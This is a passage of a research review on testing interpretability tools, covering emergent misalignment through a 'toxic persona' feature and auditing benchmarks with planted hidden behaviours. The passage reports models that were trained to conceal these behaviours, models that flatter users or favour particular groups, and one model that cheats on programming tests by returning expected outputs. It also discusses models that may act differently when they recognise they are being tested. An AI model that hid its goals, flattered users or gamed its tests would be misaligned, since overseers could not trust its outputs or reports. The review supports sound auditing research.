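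The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier used the removed features, since its answers changed on exactly the people for whom gender and profession conflict. It doesn't show that each of the 55 features mattered or that every description was right. The task also suited the method, because the judges knew the intended category and gender is easy to recognise in text. They might not have recognised an artefact such as one website's punctuation habits. Balanced data was needed to measure the result, but not to remove the features.

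### A persona that the training objective never named

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at OpenAI that revealed a category much less obvious than the profession classifier's proxy. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests from a single field, such as car maintenance, each paired with a wrong answer. The training objective rewarded the model for giving those answers and contained nothing about crime or malice. But when asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers from the same field had no such effect.

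Betley and colleagues had discovered this kind of spread in a model trained to write insecure code and called it *emergent misalignment*. To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pretraining text.
2. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions, before and after training on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
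3. They added each of these directions to the activations of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same ten directions in the models trained on wrong answers.
5. They read the texts that activated each feature most and named the features accordingly.

The researchers called the most influential feature the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, even though it hadn't been trained on bad advice. In the models trained on wrong answers, reducing the feature's activity suppressed malicious answers. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average activity could distinguish misaligned models from the others.

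A model can give the required wrong answers about cars because it has learned false claims about them, or because it answers as a character who gives harmful advice. Both solutions lower the loss, so the training objective did not determine which the model would learn, but they lead to different answers about money. The model seems to have relied partly on the second, using a feature that the autoencoder had found in the model's activations for ordinary text. Reinforcement learning produced the same spread to other topics, even though the model received only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation for it.

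Lowering the feature is a better test than raising it. Someone who tries raising 1,000 directions and keeps the ten that produce the most malice will naturally report directions that produce malice. Lowering played no part in the selection and took place in different models. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide independent evidence. After training that rewarded bad answers, some of them mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

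The name "toxic persona" is still an interpretation of the texts that activated the feature. The other nine features could also steer the model towards and away from misalignment, so no single feature is the whole mechanism. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with the same 10% limit on incoherence.

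### When part of a state has more effect than all of it

In the persona experiment, the directions came from an autoencoder that had no information about misalignment. Researchers also train directions specifically to change the output. *Distributed alignment search* starts from an algorithm that the network might follow and trains a direction so that swapping activations along it between two inputs gives the output the algorithm predicts. Benchmarks often treat a larger effect as better evidence that the direction represents the category.

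Tanyel and Ayvaz show why this can be wrong. Imagine a network whose state consists of two numbers and whose output equals the second number. On one input the state is $(0,0)$ and on another it is $(1,0)$. Copying the whole state from the second input to the first has no effect, because the second number is the same in both. Now copy only the part along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The difference between the states has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ in that direction, so the state moves to

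$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),$$

and the output rises by $\tfrac12$. The direction seems to carry information that affects the output, but the intervention created the effect by changing a number that never differs between the two inputs. Swapping along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, lowers the output by $\tfrac12$, and the two effects cancel.

This cancellation is an example of a general rule. If a state is split into parts along directions at right angles, then for small changes the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest pushes the output the other way. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such a part, even if that part represents the category poorly.

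Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often trained directions have a larger effect than replacing the input, in fourteen language models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and in a typical combination their effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the training loss, to target the effect of replacing the input, the trained directions typically came within 3% of that effect.

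The same comparison covered 18,221 places inside six smaller models. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, the trained direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, but a map of where the trained direction changes the output would still include places that the network may not use for the task.

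They also retested a published direction for sentiment that had scored 109.8% at a place where copying the whole state scores exactly 100%. It scored 114.7% in their test, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, so this particular excess over 100% may be due to chance.

Makelov and colleagues described the case of the two-number state as an illusion, in which the intervention activates a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Both positions have some merit, since a dormant pathway matters for steering the model but not for understanding how it answers ordinary questions.

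### Maps that fit any algorithm and networks that learned nothing

Distributed alignment search looks for straight directions. A category might have a more complicated shape, which a more flexible map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables could capture. But Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that if the map can take any form, almost any algorithm will match the network, so finding a match is uninformative.

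Suppose the map is a lookup table, and the proposed algorithm answers "horse" if and only if the variable "mane" is 1, while the classifier actually relies on a source tag. When the researcher sets "mane" to 1, the table returns a stored activation pattern that makes the classifier answer "horse", and when the researcher sets "mane" to 0, it returns one that makes the classifier answer "car". Every intervention gives the predicted answer, but only the table links manes to horses. Sutter and colleagues saw a milder sign of this even with linear maps, where interventions sometimes matched the algorithm's answers more often than the network itself answered correctly. They suggested that the map may partly learn the task.

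A control task addresses the same weakness in probes. A similar check here is to fit the same kind of map to algorithms the network can't be following, or to a network with random weights. If those maps fit equally well, the original match is weak evidence about the trained network.

Random networks are also a problem for sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders could produce readable features from networks with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that automatic descriptions can score highly even on random structure. Shi and colleagues warned about autoencoders that had barely learned, but here the network itself has learned nothing. The features are probably readable because text has its own structure. A random network still gives each word a different pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to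 "Tuesday". The description "Tuesday" would be accurate, but the category would come from the text and not from training.

Removal can also fail by leaving information behind. Fel and colleagues report that after removing a concept's direction, or using a more thorough linear method called LEACE, the concept can still be readable in a nonlinear form. The colour of an Othello disc was readable in this way, since only a nonlinear probe could compute it from "mine or yours" and "whose turn is it". If the output doesn't change after a linear removal, the network may still be using the concept in this form.

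Fel and colleagues at Goodfire also train models not to rely on a chosen concept, by penalising the output's sensitivity to that concept's direction. This training can change the representation, so the old probe may stop working even if the concept is still there. In most of their experiments, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept. A low score from a probe used in training is therefore poor evidence that a concept is gone.

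### A checklist for claims about use

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of each trained direction alongside the effect of copying the whole state. If the trained direction has the larger effect, they propose treating the excess as a product of the training objective rather than as stronger evidence. They also suggest repeating the intervention with the network's attention weights fixed, because much of the excess arises when the changed activations alter those weights. Their check concerns only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it and still represent the wrong category.

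Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know, the changes they will make to measure it, and the alternative explanations that would give the same results. Together with the experiments above, this suggests the following checks:

1. Before looking at the results, write down the category, the intervention and the output to measure.
2. Train the same probe on control labels that preserve the suspected shortcut, and include inputs from which the object in question is missing.
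3. Repeat the search on a network with random weights, and discount features that appear there just as clearly.
4. Confirm that the system does better than chance on the task. Then remove the feature and compare the effect with that of removing something similar at random.
5. Swap the feature between inputs that differ only in the category, and compare the effect with that of swapping the whole state at the same place.
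6. Raise and lower the feature, check that the answers still make sense, and do the same with random directions of equal length.
7. Test the claim on new inputs where the candidate category and its rivals predict different answers, as the biographies of male nurses and female professors did for the profession classifier.

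## Comparing the methods on models whose rule is known

For most trained models, nobody knows what rule the model has learned, so it is hard to measure how often a method finds it. Researchers therefore choose a rule or habit and train it into a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they chose, and count how often the investigator works it out. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

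Researchers measure what a tool adds by comparing investigators who have it with investigators who can only question the model. For example, if 60% of investigators find the planted rule with a sparse autoencoder and 60% find it without one, the autoencoder added nothing.

The investigator must also have no other way of finding out what the researchers planted. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the investigator is the language model GPT-6 Astra, which queries medical prediction models through a calculator program. The researchers planted each flaw in that program, so an error message could have revealed it. They therefore removed the program's code from error messages and checked that each flawed model returned its output in the same form as its clean version.

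### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In an early study of this kind, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a proxy to people who don't know about it. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a network relied on the proxy, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class trained with the proxy, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

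They tested heatmaps, scores for how much an answer depends on a concept the user names, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. When the user knew which proxy to look for, heatmaps and concept scores could reveal reliance on the tag or the stripes but worked less well for the blur. In a harder test that used only pictures without the proxy, the explanations from flawed and normal networks did not differ enough to reveal the flaw reliably.

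The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants had no warning about possible proxies, none of the explanations helped them detect the problem. With a warning, only the concept scores helped, and only when the proxy was visible.

The discovery of the source tag began with heatmaps, which could show the tag because the test set included pictures with it. Someone whose test pictures all lack the tag could not notice it this way, so the discovery conflicts with this result less than it seems to. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some of these explanations may reveal unknown proxies.

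### Decision trees over ten fields

Internal tools are hard to evaluate when a model can also describe its own rule, because a tool that seems to reveal the rule may add nothing to what investigators could have learned by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what each model would say about itself.

Zhong and colleagues used rules in the form of *decision trees*, which reach an answer by checking one property after another. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour, year and horsepower, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule uses between one and four fields. A two-field rule might accept red cars with more than 150 horsepower and cars of any other colour with 200 or less. The researchers trained each rule into a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with 100,000 examples, and kept only copies that followed it more than 95%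 of the time.

They made 720 such models in three versions. One version learned to state its true reasons, another learned to give false reasons based on fields that its rule doesn't use, and the last had no training in giving reasons. An investigator saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. The investigator consisted of two language models, GPT-5.1 to propose a rule and GPT-4.1 to apply it. Some investigators also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs. The table shows how many of their predictions were right:

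| Added to the ten answers | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

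Gradients measure how steeply the model's preference for "yes" changes with each field. Relevance patching is a related way to trace the answer back to the fields. The *logit lens* decodes activations from a middle layer as if they were about to produce the next word. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the answer.

When the model gave true reasons, reading them worked best. When its reasons were missing or false, relevance patching worked best, followed by gradients, both of which measure how each field affects the answer. The other internal tools were no better than using the ten answers alone.

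Zhong and colleagues used the car models to investigate why the other tools failed. They scored every field with each tool and analysed what made the scores vary. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only an extra 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. Scores from sparse autoencoder features were no better than chance at separating fields in the rule from other fields. The tools that failed therefore mainly revealed what information the model represents, but the investigator needed to know which information it uses.

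Relevance patching helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. The researchers scored the fields named in each proposed rule using F1, which falls when fields are missing or wrong. In models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict answers, the investigator also needs the thresholds. A rule with four fields has 16 branches, and if all are equally common, ten random inputs cover only 7.6 of them on average. Even with relevance patching, investigators correctly predicted just 60.8% of the answers for such rules.

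A tool's possible benefit also has a mathematical limit. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the ten answers and the stated reasons, and $A_1$ the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer. If questioning has already revealed everything, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve on it. The limit is loose, since even 0.005 units of information (measured with natural logarithms) would allow a gain of up to 5 percentage points.

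The limit applies only to a perfect investigator. A real one can also benefit from a tool that points to something already present in the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. They wrote a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combines their votes. Without internal access, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, matching much of relevance patching's advantage when the model gave no reasons and nearly all of it when the reasons were false. However, the program was designed for rules that are decision trees, and an investigator of an ordinary model wouldn't know the rule's form.

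The tools might also have done better with more careful use, but when Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 variations in about 25 hours, it improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points and found no new source of information. All investigators had to work from randomly chosen inputs. Questioning alone might have done better with query learning, in which the tester picks each input based on earlier answers.

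### Fourteen hidden behaviours

A yes-or-no rule over named fields is much simpler than most things people want to know about a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 broader behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

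There are four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. All were then trained not to disclose it, one model in each pair with a more effective version of this training and the other with a less effective one.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could converse with the target model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is lenient, because ten independent guesses, each with only a 4% chance of being right, would include a correct one in about a third of runs. But the same standard applied to every tool, so the comparison between tools is still informative.

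Plain chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, at 58.0%, had the target model continue passages of plain text, with a helper model writing many varied passages for it. Without the helper, the same technique was no better than plain chat. The tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less with models trained on conversations. Continuing a document probably brings out what a model learned from documents, so the tool did well partly because it matched the way the researchers planted the behaviour.

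The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect varied with the target's training:

| Target model learned from | Training not to disclose | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less effective | Change of less than 1 percentage point |
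| Documents | More effective | Success falls by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | More effective | Success falls by 3.8 percentage points |

The last kind of model was the hardest for every type of tool. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Some tools clearly helped with particular behaviours, which the averages do not show. One model had been given a planted scepticism about laws regulating AI. On an easier version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 using plain chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. It was found in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For the behaviour involving Anthropic employees,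 none of the internal tools helped. A tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the answer in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Before testing the full investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*.

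In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper model, the investigator never tried it. The helper probably made such a difference because it used the tool automatically.

Other tools drew the investigator away from better approaches. One gave it summaries of conversations that an automated tester had held with the target. After reading them, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of these runs its questions followed up ideas from the summaries. It became better at finding the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, but worse at finding a strong concern for animal welfare. Steering the target towards honesty did more harm, lowering overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

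The investigator could also see relevant evidence and still fail to draw the right conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers expected by the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which correctly indicated the topic but not what the model did with it. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

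The gap reflects both the tools and the language model acting as investigator, so a more capable model might narrow it. Presenting the tools' output better can also help. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the autoencoders and activation oracles repeatedly before the investigator could use it.

### Behaviour missing from the outputs

Questioning can reveal a behaviour only if some answer shows it. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic methods of describing how two models differ, using only the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences together. The other method passes the answers through a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for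 features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the two models being compared.

The methods did about equally well at predicting differences in answers to new prompts. The simple method tended to describe behaviour, while the autoencoder method tended to pick out symbols. For example, both methods detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, but the simple method described these as tables and the autoencoder method as vertical bars and hyphens.

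Both methods missed the planted behaviour in one model, which assumed that its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found afterwards that the assumption never appeared in the answers. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to express it, and even when given one, it does so only rarely and inconsistently. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. Prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might also have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect that it was there.

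### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours provide a known answer but may be unrepresentative. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on mistakes and oddities that models produce without special training. Nobody knows the full cause of such behaviour, so the researchers scored predictions of what editing the prompt would do.

They ran each target model 30 times on each of many real prompts and had a language model pick out unexpected behaviour. An investigator then made between five and 15 edits to the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each one. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

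`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The function, whose inputs were named "max" and "min", returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers. Gemma had used the original names as a proxy for what the inputs do, instead of following the arithmetic.

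These experiments supplied the questions for the tools, each a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The gap between these limits excludes most chance results, since the difference between two rates measured on 30 answers each has a standard error of at most 13 points.

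Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than Haiku 4.5, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some tests it could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model in the main test. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and it didn't change after another model, Claude Fable 5, spent a night making automatic adjustments.

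The tools changed individual predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Zhong and colleagues found much the same weakness in the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

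Karvonen and colleagues let no tool change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also didn't test gradient-based tools, the only kind that consistently helped in *Pando*. Their result is therefore strong evidence against reading activations as a way to predict these edits, but it isn't evidence against interventions.

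It also has limited practical importance for behaviour like the misread function, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit, and a full investigation costs only one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues point out that internal tools are most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model acted differently because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions whose answers can be checked, it deserves less trust on questions like these.

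Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This challenges the defence of internal tools as a way to suggest hypotheses rather than judge them. However, four cases are too few to settle the matter, and a cause is easier to guess when someone has already described the behaviour clearly.

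### Whether planted rules resemble natural ones

Activation-reading tools had done well in several earlier tests on planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this was because a reader could look for active ideas unrelated to the conversation, such as the secret word in a model that hides one. With the misread function, the cause was in the prompt itself, so nothing in the activations seemed out of place.

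Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how visible planted behaviour can be in a model's activations. They studied 33 models finetuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the finetuned model's activations made it write about its training topic, even when the prompt was about something else.

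An investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models using at most five prompts, while an investigator without it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This is one of the largest advantages reported for an internal tool, but it depends on having the original model for comparison.

The trace probably comes from a shortcut in the training objective. If every training text is about cakes, a constant push towards cake-related words lowers the loss on all of them. The model can apply this push everywhere, because training includes no unrelated texts on which it would raise the loss. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations along this direction with those of the original model. The loss on the training texts rose, and for two of the three models the loss on ordinary text fell. The trace became much weaker when they mixed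 unrelated texts into the training. Training on a broad range of conversations, as companies do to make chatbots, left little or no trace.

The result of a tool test can therefore depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the habit appeared about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 16.3% for models that had learned a habit by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers worked the habit into a stage of the model's normal training. This last method is probably closer to how habits arise by themselves.

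Mixing in unrelated texts did not reliably make the habit harder to find in this study. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. The models were small and the habits simple, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. But the same habit, at the same strength, gave very different scores in different kinds of planted model, so a score from one kind can't be taken as the tool's general success rate. Results also depend on the type of behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools tested helped an investigator find a planted racial bias in medical models, but steering made an age bias harder to find.

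Researchers added most of these behaviours in a separate round of training to language models that already worked well, whereas the horse classifier learned to use the source tag while it was learning to recognise horses. Adebayo and colleagues' planted proxies are closer to natural ones in this respect, because their networks learned the tag or the blur together with the task.

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative even if the rules are unrealistic, because a tool that can't find a simple rule is unlikely to find a complicated one. This is reasonable but not certain, because a planted rule may be added late and use few of the model's existing features, while a natural category may have a clear feature of its own, as the "toxic persona" did in GPT-4o.

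### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would give every investigator the same answers from the target, as *Pando* did, and the same help in using them. In AuditBench, plain-text continuation went from useless to the best tool once a helper model wrote the prompts. If only the prompting tools have such a helper, the difference between them and the internal tools may come from the helper. The number of prompts also matters. In *Pando*, relevance patching had an advantage of about 10 percentage points when investigators saw only three answers, and this advantage shrank as they saw more.

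All investigators should also have the same access to an original version of the model. This access made most tools more successful in the study by Szablewski and colleagues, but investigators of a newly developed system often have no suitable model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend matching how often the planted behaviour appears, because any method can find a more frequent behaviour more easily. Researchers also need to compare new tools with established ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out planted behaviour without knowledge of what triggers it, but leaves the comparison with other methods to future work.

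The tests should include models with nothing planted. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a behaviour that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues measured false alarms and found that heatmaps could make a network appear to rely on a tag it ignored.

False alarms matter most when hidden behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator finds it in 58% of them but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. The investigator would report about 12 real behaviours and 98 false ones, so only about one in nine reports would be right. A second investigator with a lower success rate but few false alarms could be more useful, but a benchmark that contains only flawed models would rank it below the first.
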